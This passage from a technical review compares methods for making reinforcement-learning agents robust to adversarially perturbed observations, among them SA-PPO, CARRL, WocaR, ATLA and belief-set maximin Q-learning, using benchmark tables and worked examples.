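| SA-PPO with a self-adjusting weight | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |

On Walker2d, SA-PPO and RADIAL both fail almost completely, while the combination keeps 87% of its return. In the 2020 test, SA-PPO still scored more than 2,000 on this robot under attack. The two SA-PPO scores are not directly comparable because the agents and settings differ, but the lower new score suggests that the earlier attacks missed serious weaknesses. On Hopper, no method in the table does better than the plain SA-PPO penalty.

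The last row of the table comes from a method that adjusts $\kappa$ during training. The designer chooses a tolerance, such as losing at most 20% of the return under attack. The algorithm raises $\kappa$ when the theorem's bound exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise. Applied literally, this rule is too strict, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ and steady rewards, a 20% tolerance requires an average distance of 0.001. Andam and colleagues therefore rescale the penalty's gradient so that it does not outweigh the return objective, which means the tolerance no longer caps the actual loss. Their Hopper agent lost 53% with a tolerance of 20%, and their Walker2d agent lost 33% with a tolerance of 10%. The method is better understood as a way to tune $\kappa$ automatically, and it did this well on two of the three robots.

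### Changes outside the perturbation set

These methods all protect against changes of a chosen kind and size, and may not protect against others. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested Atari agents on screens with altered brightness or contrast, slight rotation, or compression artefacts. Undefended agents performed better than agents trained with RADIAL or the SA-DQN penalty. A small rotation changes many pixels by far more than 1/255, so the training did not cover it, but that alone does not explain why the defended agents did worse.

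Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that bounds on a network's output also exist for rotations and colour changes, so the same training could include them. The designer would still have to list in advance every kind of change the agent might meet.

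## Training for the worst-case value

To keep away from a cliff edge, an agent has to account for the harm an attack could cause there. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two bridges over a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. An agent that sees clearly may prefer the short bridge, but in heavy fog the wide one may be the better choice.

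Researchers have built this kind of foresight into either the agent's training or the way it picks actions. CARRL changes how the agent picks its actions but not how it is trained. WocaR learns a second set of values that account for future attacks. ATLA trains the agent against an attacker that learns alongside it.

### CARRL: acting on a guaranteed lower bound

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ordinary Q-network trained on true states. When the agent receives an observation $\hat{s}$, CARRL computes for each action a number that the network's value cannot fall below anywhere in the perturbation set. The agent takes the action for which this number is highest:

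$$a_{\mathrm{CARRL}} = \arg\max_a Q_{\mathrm{low}}(\hat{s},a), \qquad Q_{\mathrm{low}}(\hat{s},a) \le \min_{s \in B(\hat{s})} Q(s,a).$$

This is the maximin rule with a bound in place of the exact minimum, which would take too long to compute at every step.

CARRL computes the bound by enclosing the output of each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input can range from −1 to 3, the two lines are parallel with slope 3/4. The lower line reaches −0.75 at the left end, although the unit never outputs less than zero, and this error grows as the input range widens. Once every unit has linear bounds, the whole network does too, and a formula gives the minimum of the network's lower bound over the perturbation set without a search. On a small network, computing the bound raised the time per decision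 from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds.

CARRL also certifies a limit on how much worse the chosen action could be than the best action for the unknown true state. If the chosen action's value is at least 6 and no action's value exceeds 9 anywhere in the perturbation set, the difference is at most 3.

This certificate holds only if the network's values are correct, which training does not ensure. Those values also assume the agent will see its true state from the next step onwards, so the certificate covers one false reading but not several in a row.

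In a task where a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps, an attack with a budget of 0.075 cut an ordinary DQN's score from 200 to 105. CARRL, assuming a budget of 0.1, scored the full 200. Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL on Pong against an attacker who shifts the ball down the screen by up to seven pixels. An undefended agent then puts its paddle too low, and reading the image more accurately would not help because the altered screen looks like a normal one. The sensible response is to place the paddle in the middle of the possible ball positions. CARRL recovered much of the lost score, and did best when its assumed budget was close to the attacker's.

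### WocaR: values that assume future attacks

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argues that bounds like CARRL's ignore later attacks, so an action that looks safe now may lead to a state where the next attack does great harm. The paper's method, WocaR, trains a second critic network to estimate each action's value if attacks continue from the next step on.

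For a deterministic policy $\pi$, the actions that an attacker can make the agent take are

$$A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s) = \{\pi(\hat{s}) : \hat{s} \in B(s)\}.$$

The worst-attack Bellman operator takes the lowest value over this set at the next state:

$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}_\pi Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \min_{a' \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state where its policy would take an action worth 10, but a false reading could make it take one worth 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, while the worst-case target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. An action worth 2 would not lower the worst-case target if no permitted reading could trigger it.

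Liang and colleagues prove that this operator is a contraction, much as Zhang and colleagues did for the worst-case state value, and that applying it repeatedly converges to the policy's worst-case action values. The proof requires a fixed policy, because the policy determines the set. In WocaR, the policy changes throughout training, so the critic's target values keep changing and its estimates lag behind them.

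Finding $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ exactly would mean checking every permitted observation, so WocaR uses convex relaxation to bound the policy network's output instead. With a finite list of actions, it keeps each action whose highest possible score exceeds every other action's lowest possible score. For a robot, it keeps every combination of torques within each joint's bounds, including combinations that no single observation would produce, and searches them with 50 steps of gradient descent.

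The resulting set contains every action the attacker can cause and usually some that the attacker cannot. With an accurate critic, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case value, but it can be much too low. In the example above, if the set wrongly includes an action worth 1, the target falls from 4.6 to 1.9.

Because the attack is modeled only by the minimum in the target, the critic can learn from ordinary stored experience, and WocaR never has to run an attacker in the environment.

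### How WocaR uses the second critic

WocaR trains the policy on a sum of three losses. With $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ for the ordinary training loss and $\underline{Q}_\pi$ for the worst-case critic, the sum over a batch of $N$ states is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} - \frac{\kappa_w}{N} \sum_s \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \underline{Q}_\pi(s,a) + \frac{\kappa_c}{N} \sum_s w(s) \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big).$$

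The ordinary loss favours actions with a high natural value, and the next term favours actions with a high worst-case value. Suppose one route is worth 10 without attacks and 4 under attack, while a safer route is worth 7 without attacks and 6 under attack. An agent that maximises a weighted average of the two values will take the safer route if the worst-case value has a weight above 0.6. In the Atari version, that weight rises from 0 to 0.5 during training.

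The last term is a consistency penalty like SA-PPO's, where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. WocaR multiplies it by a state-importance weight,

$$w(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a),$$

which is large where a wrong action would be costly. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when nothing the agent does makes much difference.

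WocaR therefore combines worst-case and consistency training, and it needs both. The worst-case term values each action at the true state and assumes false readings only afterwards. It teaches the agent to avoid the cliff edge, but not to allow for a false present reading. The consistency penalty makes it harder for an attack on the present reading to change the action. CARRL, by contrast, allows for a false reading now but not later.

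### What WocaR gained

Liang and colleagues mainly compare WocaR with PA-ATLA, which trains an agent against the PA-AD attacker. Under PA-AD attack on Walker2d, WocaR's return was 2,722 and PA-ATLA's was 2,248. The 21% difference supports their claim of 20% more worst-case reward. They also say WocaR needs about half as much training, and their figures are slightly better than that, at 2 million steps of experience against 5 million for PA-ATLA. When they stopped PA-ATLA at 2 million steps, its return under attack was only 1,987. Without an attack, the fully trained agents scored almost the same, 4,156 for WocaR and 4,178 for PA-ATLA.

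The result on Walker2d may not be easy to reproduce. In Li and colleagues' later tests, WocaR's lowest return on this robot was only slightly above SA-PPO's.

In Atari games, WocaR took 18 hours to train, about as long as RADIAL and half as long as SA-DQN. In RoadRunner, under the PA-AD attack with a budget of 3/255, WocaR scored 8,239 points and RADIAL scored 1,290. Liang and colleagues describe this as a 539% improvement, but WocaR lost more than four fifths of the 44,156 points it scored without an attack. In BankHeist the gain is smaller but more useful, since WocaR kept 754 of its 1,220 points and RADIAL kept 508 of its 1,178.

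Liang and colleagues also tested WocaR with parts removed. Removing the state-importance weight made it less robust on all four MuJoCo robots, and adding the weight to SA-PPO made SA-PPO more robust. Removing the whole consistency penalty also hurt performance, but on Hopper, WocaR without the penalty still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA, so the worst-case term contributes a good deal by itself. Raising $\kappa_w$ increased the return under attack and lowered the natural return.

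The critic's estimates rose and fell with the agent's actual return under attack. But training rescales the rewards, so the estimates and the returns are on different scales, and comparing them cannot show how far the estimates lie below the true worst-case value.

### Training against a learned attacker

The worst-case term in WocaR depends on bounds, which can be loose. An alternative is to train the agent against a learned attacker. Zhang and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

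The attacker is the learned one described earlier, which faces an ordinary MDP as long as the agent's policy is fixed. Its state is the true state $s$, and its action is the observation $\hat{s}$ that it shows. The agent responds to $\hat{s}$ with known probabilities, so we can treat its response as part of the environment:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \hat{R}(s,\hat{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, R(s,a).$$

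If the car brakes with probability 0.9 when it sees $\hat{s}$, then for the attacker, showing $\hat{s}$ is an action that makes the car brake with that probability. The next state and the attacker's reward depend only on $s$ and $\hat{s}$, as an MDP requires. PPO can therefore train the attacker by running the agent and reversing the sign of its reward, without access to the agent's network.

ATLA uses PPO to train the attacker and the agent in alternation. It updates the attacker on one batch of experience while holding the agent fixed, then updates the agent while holding the attacker fixed. The agent sees altered observations throughout its training, so unlike CARRL and WocaR, it learns to cope with false readings both at the current step and at later ones. With the attacker fixed, the agent faces a POMDP, so Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents an LSTM, a network that carries information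 from one step to the next.

Training the agent and the attacker in turn may not converge to a good policy. In the ring of three states, an attacker can defeat the ordinary optimal policy by misreporting the states, and the agent can recover all the lost reward by reversing the reports. The attacker's best reply is then to report $S_1$ truthfully and report $S_2$ in the other two states, which makes the original policy optimal again. If each side fully adapted to the other in turn, they would repeat this cycle forever and never find the coin-toss policy, which guarantees 50.

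Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably on their robots, but robustness did not improve steadily. On Hopper, the return under Robust Sarsa attacks fell from 3,181 after 80% of training to 2,244 at the end.

They trained 21 agents with each method and attacked the median one with hundreds of attackers. Each cell below gives the natural return, followed by the lowest return under six types of attack.

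| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and consistency penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

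Without memory, ATLA does worse under attack than SA-PPO on all four robots. (According to the paper's text, it wins on Hopper and Walker2d, but these figures contradict that.) Memory helps on every robot, but only when the agent trains against the attacker, which gives it a reason to use the past. An ordinary PPO agent with memory scored −886 on HalfCheetah and −513 on Ant under attack.

The largest gains come from adding the consistency penalty, which raises the lowest return on Ant from 716 to 3,765. Ant has many inputs, so an attacker can exploit small errors in the network in many ways, and training against one attacker at a time probably corrects too few of those errors. The penalty alone was not enough either. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues increased SA-PPO's penalty until its natural return fell to 1,436, but SA-PPO still did worse than ATLA under attack.

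Training took 5 million steps for ATLA and 2 million for SA-PPO on every robot except Ant, where both took 10 million. In Liang and colleagues' timings on Hopper, ATLA needed 5.6 hours, SA-PPO 3.0 and WocaR 2.3.

### Overfitting to the training attacker

An agent trained against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to others. Zhang and colleagues saw this with an older method, which trains the agent against a fairly weak attack based on the gradients of a value network. On Hopper, that agent's return was 2,755 without an attack and 2,681 under the kind of attack it had trained on. Under their learned attacker, its return fell to 291, lower than that of an agent with no defence.

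ATLA's attacker is much stronger, but the problem remains. Sun and colleagues attacked ATLA agents with PA-AD, then trained against PA-AD to produce PA-ATLA. The table gives returns under a newly trained ATLA-type attacker, then under PA-AD. The ATLA agents have memory and the consistency penalty. WocaR's results, from Liang and colleagues, are for an agent trained against neither attacker.

| Robot | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR |
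|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 | 2,390 / 2,579 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 | 3,770 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 | 5,365 / 4,269 |
| Ant | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 | 3,822 / 3,164 |

The fall from 3,765 to 220 on Ant looks like severe overfitting, but PA-AD is also a stronger attack on this robot. It cut an undefended Ant's score to −2,580, while the other attacker cut it to −872.

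HalfCheetah gives clearer evidence. PA-AD did slightly less damage to an undefended agent than ATLA's attacker did, yet switching from ATLA's attacker to PA-AD halved the ATLA agent's return. The same switch reduced WocaR's return by only a fifth. Hopper shows the same pattern with the attackers reversed. PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD, keeps a return of 2,521 against that attacker but only 1,529 against ATLA's, although PA-AD does more damage to an undefended agent.

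Liang and colleagues observed that their Walker agent learned to hop on one leg when trained with PA-ATLA, and to lower its body when trained with WocaR. They suggest that the hopping is a sign of overfitting to one attacker, though a strange gait is weak evidence on its own.

An imperfect attacker also makes the agent look safer than it is. The return under a learned attacker is only an upper limit on the worst-case value, because a better attacker might do more damage. Training against a learned attacker therefore risks leaving the agent too incautious. WocaR's estimate, which is based on bounds, can instead be too low, and training on it risks making the agent overly cautious.

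### Doing without the second learner

Later work has tried to keep ATLA's attacker without training it separately. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the attacker's value is the agent's worst-case value with the sign reversed, so learning both is redundant. Their method, VALT, derives the attacker from the agent's value network and needs no extra interaction with the environment.

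VALT can also be used with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns from stored experience. ATLA's attacker has to learn from the current agent's behaviour, and stored experience soon becomes out of date because the agent keeps changing. To make the mathematics tractable, VALT penalises the attacker for departing too far from random noise, so the agent trains against a milder attack than the strict worst case.

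*TCRL* (2026) applies an idea like WocaR's to tasks that have a safety limit as well as a reward. One network estimates the highest safety cost an attack could cause, again without building an attacker, and training keeps this estimate within the limit.

### Where the caution comes from

Critics often say that worst-case training makes agents too cautious. Excess caution can have several causes, some easier to remove than others.

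Loose bounds are one possible cause, but they seem to matter little when the budget is small. Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower method that computes tighter bounds, using a simulation where a robot avoids a pedestrian. At budgets below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action more than 99% of the time. At larger budgets, the bounds became much looser. In one case, the lowest sampled value was 0.3, while the certified bound was 0.16. Nobody has made the same comparison for WocaR, although Liang and colleagues expect tighter bounds to improve it.

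Assuming too large a budget does more damage. With an assumed error of 2.0 in the pedestrian's position, the CARRL robot ran away and never reached its goal, even though its observations were accurate. Some of this came from looser bounds, and some from the robot wandering into situations that were not in its network's training. In Pong, CARRL's score also fell once the assumed shift exceeded the real one. Neither loose bounds nor a search error can explain that drop, because Pong has few enough possible ball positions for CARRL to check them all. A designer who does not know the attacker's budget has to guess, and will lose reward by guessing too high. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same difficulty in training, where attacks of a fixed strength tend to be either too destructive or too conservative.

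WocaR and ATLA also assume that an attack can come at every step. How much this distorts a decision depends on whether the agent can recover from an attack. Suppose a route open to attack gives a reward of 1 per step, and a safe route gives 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they are worth 100 and 60 if no attack comes. If an attack removes only that step's reward, the risky route is better as long as attacks hit fewer than 40% of steps. A worst-case agent still takes the safe route, because it assumes constant attack and values the risky one at zero. But if a single attack ends all future reward, the safe route is better once the chance of an attack at each step exceeds about 0.7%, so the worst-case agent chooses wrongly only when attacks are rarer than that.

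Some caution remains even when the bounds are exact and the budget is right, because the objective does not measure how well the agent does when nobody attacks. Venkatesh and colleagues found this in a small grid world, where they could compute the exact minimum over all positions consistent with the agent's history. Without an attacker, the maximin agent was still too cautious, because it could rarely narrow its position down to a single cell.

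Venkatesh and colleagues took each trained Q-function and changed only the rule for choosing actions. Most of the protection came from using the maximin rule at test time. Training with worst-case targets added a smaller gain in the grid world and no measurable gain in a continuous version of it. Training for the worst case but acting normally avoids searching for the worst state at every step, but in these tests it gave up most of the protection.

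Agents that gathered experience under attack but learned from ordinary Bellman targets did about as well under attack as agents trained with standard Q-learning. This makes sense because those targets used the true states, so the agents were still learning the values of an environment without false observations.

These results apply to Q-learning in small environments and do not show that all robustness has to come from a search at test time. Robots trained with ATLA and WocaR, which use no such search, keep far more of their return under attack than undefended robots. Both methods also lose fairly little natural return, meaning return without an attack, at the tested budgets. Compared with ordinary PPO, WocaR's natural return was 15% lower on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Walker2d and 2% lower on Ant, but 14% higher on Hopper.

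## Narrowing the set of possible true states

CARRL treats every state within the perturbation budget of the observation as possible. An agent that remembers its earlier observations and actions can often rule some of those states out. If a car was at least two metres from a wall and has since moved half a metre towards it, the car can't be one metre from the wall now, whatever the sensor reads.

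Sun and Zheng built this kind of memory into a method called belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. Their agent keeps a belief set of the states that could still be the true one, given everything it has observed and done. It applies the maximin rule to that set both when it acts and when it learns its values.

### Updating the set

The belief set $M_0$ starts as all states within the budget of the first observation. After each action $a_t$, the agent collects every state that the action could have led to from somewhere in the set. When the next observation $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ arrives, the agent keeps only the states within the budget of it:

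$$M'_t = \{s' : P(s' \mid s,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = M'_t \cap B(\hat{s}_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the agent moves along a line of numbered cells, and each observation is off by at most one cell. If the agent observes 5, its possible true cells are {4, 5, 6}. It moves right, which changes the set to {5, 6, 7}, and observes 7. That observation is consistent with cells 6, 7 and 8, so {6, 7} remains. The agent moves right again, which changes the set to {7, 8}, and observes 9, which leaves only {8}. The three observations together identify the agent's true cell, although two of them were wrong.

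The set shrank because the errors varied. The first observation was one cell too low, the second was correct and the third was one cell too high. Away from the ends of the line, the number of cells left is three minus the difference between the highest and lowest error so far. If every observation is correct, that difference is zero and the set never shrinks below three cells. The same happens if every observation is one cell too high, and the agent cannot tell these two cases apart. So the agent may have to stay cautious even when nobody is attacking, and an attacker who varies the errors can leave the agent better informed than an accurate sensor would.

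The set always contains the true state if the agent knows which moves are possible and does not underestimate the budget. Underestimating it can make the agent certain of the wrong state. Suppose the agent assumes that observations are off by at most one cell, but it is in cell 7 and observes 5. Its set is {4, 5, 6}. It then moves right to cell 8 and correctly observes 8. The move shifts the set to {5, 6, 7}, and the observation allows only {7, 8, 9}, which leaves {7}.

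The update requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes the same kind of update, under the name "belief support", for agents that don't know the probabilities in their POMDP.

### From the set to an action

The agent chooses each action by applying the maximin rule to $M_t$. In the deep-learning version, the Bellman target applies the same rule to the belief set at the next step:

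$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{m \in M_{t+1}} Q(m,a').$$

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 and arrives in cell 6, and its belief set is {6, 7}. Moving right is worth 8 in cell 6 and 3 in cell 7, while moving left is worth 5 and 4, respectively. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary target is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. The maximin rule picks left, whose lowest value is 4, so the pessimistic target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. This target uses the value of moving left in cell 7, although the agent is in cell 6. Sun and Zheng's version for small state spaces instead uses the chosen action's value at the true state, which gives $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. This target is never lower than the deep version's target for the same belief set.

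Both versions use a Q-function defined over single states rather than belief sets, so shrinking the set adds little to an action's value. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) addresses a related control problem in which disturbances lie in bounded sets with unknown distributions. Its method summarises the history in an "information state" and computes the best strategy by dynamic programming on that summary. An action's value can then include the benefit of what it reveals, but the computation has to cover every summary the agent might reach.

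Pessimistic updates need not converge. In Sun and Zheng's counterexample, every action leads to the same state, and the attacker can report any state as any other. Two value estimates differ by at most 10. Under the first, the maximin rule picks an action worth 11 in that state, and under the second it picks a different action, worth 0. After one update, the estimates differ by $11\gamma$, so the update increases their difference when $\gamma$ exceeds 10/11.

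Sun and Zheng nevertheless prove a bound on the loss. It covers a version that knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities and uses no memory, so it considers every state within $\epsilon$ of the observation. The proof assumes that no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, and that rewards and transition probabilities change by at most $l_r$ and $l_p$ per unit of distance between states. The state that decides the agent's action can be up to $2\epsilon$ from the true one, because each lies within $\epsilon$ of the observation. In the long run, the agent's value under attack is below the best possible value without an attack by at most

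$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot 2\epsilon\gamma \Big( l_r + l_p |S| \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \Big).$$

The bracketed term bounds how much an action's value can differ between two states one unit apart. Multiplying it by $2\epsilon\gamma$ gives the largest error pessimism can add in one update, and the fraction accounts for these errors building up over time.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 19,900. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 100, and transition probabilities are the same in every state, so $l_p = 0$. Guaranteeing a loss below 10 still requires $\epsilon l_r$ to be below about 0.00025. The assumptions also fail in the continuous grid world where Sun and Zheng tested the method. The number of states $|S|$ is infinite there, and moves are deterministic, so a tiny change in the starting position can change the probability of reaching a given point from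 one to zero. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the budget shrinks to zero in smooth, finite environments, but it gives no useful bound at the budgets used in the experiments.

### Particles and purified screens

On a small grid the agent can simply list its belief set. Sun and Zheng developed two approximations for larger problems.

BP-DQN is meant for states that consist of a few numbers. It uses a particle filter network, a recurrent network that keeps 30 weighted guesses, or particles, based on past observations and actions. The network turns each particle into a predicted true state, and the agent takes the minimum over the 30 predictions. Sun and Zheng trained this network on 30 runs in which both the agent and the attacker acted at random. The predictions may not include the true state, especially if the attacker behaves very differently from a random one.

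DP-DQN is meant for screen images and uses a diffusion model. During training, Gaussian noise is added to real game screens in small steps, and a network learns to undo each step. DP-DQN then starts from the observed screen, rather than the pure noise a diffusion model uses to create a new image, and runs only a few of the noise-removing steps. These steps are partly random, so DP-DQN can produce four slightly different "purified" screens, which it treats as the belief set.

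Purification works because pixel noise produces screens that the game never would. A white bar in Pong always has a brightness of 236 out of 255. An attack with a budget of 15/255 can change its pixels to any brightness from 221 to 251, and a model trained on real screens can move them back towards 236. DP-DQN needs no history to do this. But purification works poorly for position readings, because a false value looks just like a true one.

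*DMBP* also uses a diffusion model to recover true states, for agents that learn only from recorded data. Both defences work by removing noise, so they are vulnerable to an attacker who does more than add it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to attack agents with realistic images that contain little noise but show a different situation, such as a crossing without the pedestrian who is actually there.

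Sun and Zheng say that DP-DQN doesn't need to know the attack budget, and they did use the same trained policy at every budget. But they ran 10 noise-removing steps against the two smaller budgets and 30 against the largest. For a faster version of DP-DQN in Pong, they chose the settings separately for each attack, which a real defender could not do. They found that extra steps do not lower the score, so a defender could always use the larger number and accept slower decisions. Speed is a problem, though, because the original version processes 6.6 frames per second in Pong and the faster one 93, compared with 502 for SA-DQN.

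Both methods also rely on access to true states during training. Sun and Zheng trained BP-DQN on attacked observations instead, using 30 clean runs to train the particle filter. At a budget of 0.1, its return fell from 165 to 102 under PGD and from 172 to 79 under PA-AD. They describe the loss from noisy training as small. That is true of DP-DQN in Freeway, where most scores fell by one or two points, but not of these BP-DQN results.

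### Maximin and belief apart

BP-DQN and DP-DQN did much better than consistency-trained agents at large budgets. Sun and Zheng tested how much each component contributed. In their grid world, which is ten units wide, the agent gains 200 for reaching the gold, loses 50 for hitting the bomb and loses 1 per step. The table gives average scores over ten episodes.

| Test | Maximin alone | Belief alone | Both |
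|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous grid, PGD, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | −71 | 46 | 176 |
| Pong, PA-AD, 15/255 | −21 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

On the grid, the agent needs both purification and the maximin rule. An error of 0.5 is as long as one of the agent's moves, so with the maximin rule alone the agent has to allow for too many positions. In Pong, purification accounts for almost all of the improvement, and the maximin rule adds at most half a point.

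However, the comparison does not fully separate the effects of beliefs and the maximin rule. The "maximin alone" agent used values that BP-DQN or DP-DQN had learned with belief sets, but at test time it took the minimum over random states near the observation. The "belief alone" agent used an ordinary DQN and a single predicted state, so it lacked both the maximin rule and pessimistic training. The results therefore cannot show whether the maximin rule matters during training, at test time or both.

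### Swapping the target and the test rule

Venkatesh and colleagues addressed this question by training a second kind of agent, PB-GT. It gathers experience as pessimistic Q-learning does, acting cautiously under attack, but learns from the ordinary Bellman target. They then tested each agent's learned values with both maximin over the belief set and the greedy rule, which takes the highest-valued action as if the observation were the true state.

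They repeated the procedure 500 times on the five-by-five grid, using a different random seed each time. In each repetition, they trained an ordinary Q-learning agent for 2,000 episodes, then continued for 500 more with each of the two methods. They tested every combination under 22 conditions, one without an attack and 21 with a learned attacker, with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. In the table, "own attackers" means the three attackers trained against that type of agent, and "worst of 22" means the lowest score in each repetition, averaged over all repetitions.

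| Learning target | Test rule | No attack | Own attackers | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | greedy | 7.35 | −612 | −969 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7.45 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | maximin | −687 | −435 | −744 |

The maximin rule had a better worst score than the greedy rule in 89.6% of repetitions with the pessimistic values and in 76.4% with PB-GT's values. The pessimistic target helped less often. When both agents used the maximin rule, the one trained on the pessimistic target had the better worst score in 65.4% of repetitions.

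The averages only partly support Venkatesh and colleagues' conclusion that most of the protection comes from the rule used at test time. Switching PB-GT from the greedy rule to maximin raises the average worst score by 102 points, and then switching to the pessimistic target raises it by another 104. With the greedy rule, the pessimistic target doesn't help. On this grid, maximin seems to work best when it is used both in training and at test time. The evidence is stronger that pessimistic training cannot replace the search at test time.

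None of these agents is robust in absolute terms. The worst scores are close to the lowest possible, about −1,000, which an agent gets by wandering until the step limit. An agent that ignored its observations and moved at random would reach the gold or the bomb in about 35 steps on average, even from the least favourable cell, so no attack could push its expected return below about −45. As with the coin toss in the ring of three states, the attacker cannot influence random moves, whereas a deterministic rule can get stuck in a loop. The differences in the table probably come mostly from how often each agent gets stuck.

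### Worse off without an attacker

The pessimistic agent with the maximin rule scored −687 when nobody was attacking, lower than the −435 it scored against its own attackers. When Venkatesh and colleagues applied the greedy rule to the same learned values at the true position, the median return was 7.09, close to that of ordinary Q-learning, so the learned values were not the main problem. The mean was −15 because a minority of repetitions went badly.

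They logged the belief sets in 50 of the repetitions to find the cause. Without an attack, about 70% of episodes ran into the 1,000-step limit, and the set contained 3.64 cells on average. Under attack, the average fell to 2.53 cells. This matches the line example, where varying errors narrow the set and accurate observations do not.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the loss is so large because one cell is a big error on a map five cells wide, where the belief set often reaches cells next to the bomb. Sun and Zheng allowed errors of at most 0.5 on a map ten units wide. In the Atari games, the original DP-DQN lost only about 1 point in Pong and 5 in Freeway when nobody was attacking. Venkatesh and colleagues have not yet tested their explanation on a larger grid. They also point out that the result does not contradict Sun and Zheng's bound, which is infinite here because the grid has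 no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

There may also be a simpler cause. The belief set starts with all 25 cells, including the gold and the bomb. An agent whose episode is still running cannot be on either, but the update does not remove them. If the value table holds zero for those two cells, as it would if their entries started at zero and were never updated, the lowest value next to the gold is zero for almost every action. The agent then cannot tell a step onto the gold from a step into a wall. Removing the two cells from the set would be an easy way to test this.

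As a remedy, Venkatesh and colleagues propose using the maximin rule only when the belief set is large or the greedy rule's top two actions have similar values. The first condition looks unpromising because the set on this grid is larger when there is no attacker. The second could help because it would let the agent act normally wherever one action is clearly best.

An attacker can also exploit the belief set. Sun and Zheng left designing such an attacker as an open problem, and Venkatesh and colleagues trained six attackers that see the agent's belief set as well as its true position. The pessimistic agent with the maximin rule scored −159 against attackers that see only the position and −435 against those that also see the belief set. PB-GT's score with the maximin rule fell from −352 to −611.

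Even these attackers are far from the strongest possible. Any of them could have reported the true position at every step, which would have lowered the pessimistic agent's average score to −687. In 268 of the 500 repetitions, the no-attack condition alone had the lowest of the 22 scores. Testing the agent only against these attackers would have made it look much more robust than it is.

### Boxes instead of lists

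For continuous states, Venkatesh and colleagues replace the list of cells with a box, a range for each coordinate. They move the box according to the known dynamics, then remove the parts that the new observation rules out. Unlike BP-DQN's particles, the box always contains the true state, but the method requires an exact model of the environment. The agent also checks only a few points in the box, so it can miss the lowest value.

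The continuous grid is the same size as the small one, with moves of 0.5, a barrier, and a second bomb beside the gold. Readings can be off by up to 0.25 in each direction. The table gives averages over ten seeds. The search attack tries 32 false positions at each step and shows the agent the most damaging one.

| Agent | Test rule | No attack | Search attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
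| Ordinary Q-learning | greedy | 4.08 | −20.75 | −18.12 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 4.60 | −16.12 | −14.06 |
| Pessimistic, with memory | maximin | 3.67 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| Pessimistic, without memory | maximin | −0.55 | −26.02 | −28.22 |

The method works well here when the agent has memory, losing little performance without an attack and only slightly more under one. Without memory, it does worse than ordinary Q-learning in every column, which supports Sun and Zheng's finding that maximin needs a narrowed set of possible true states.

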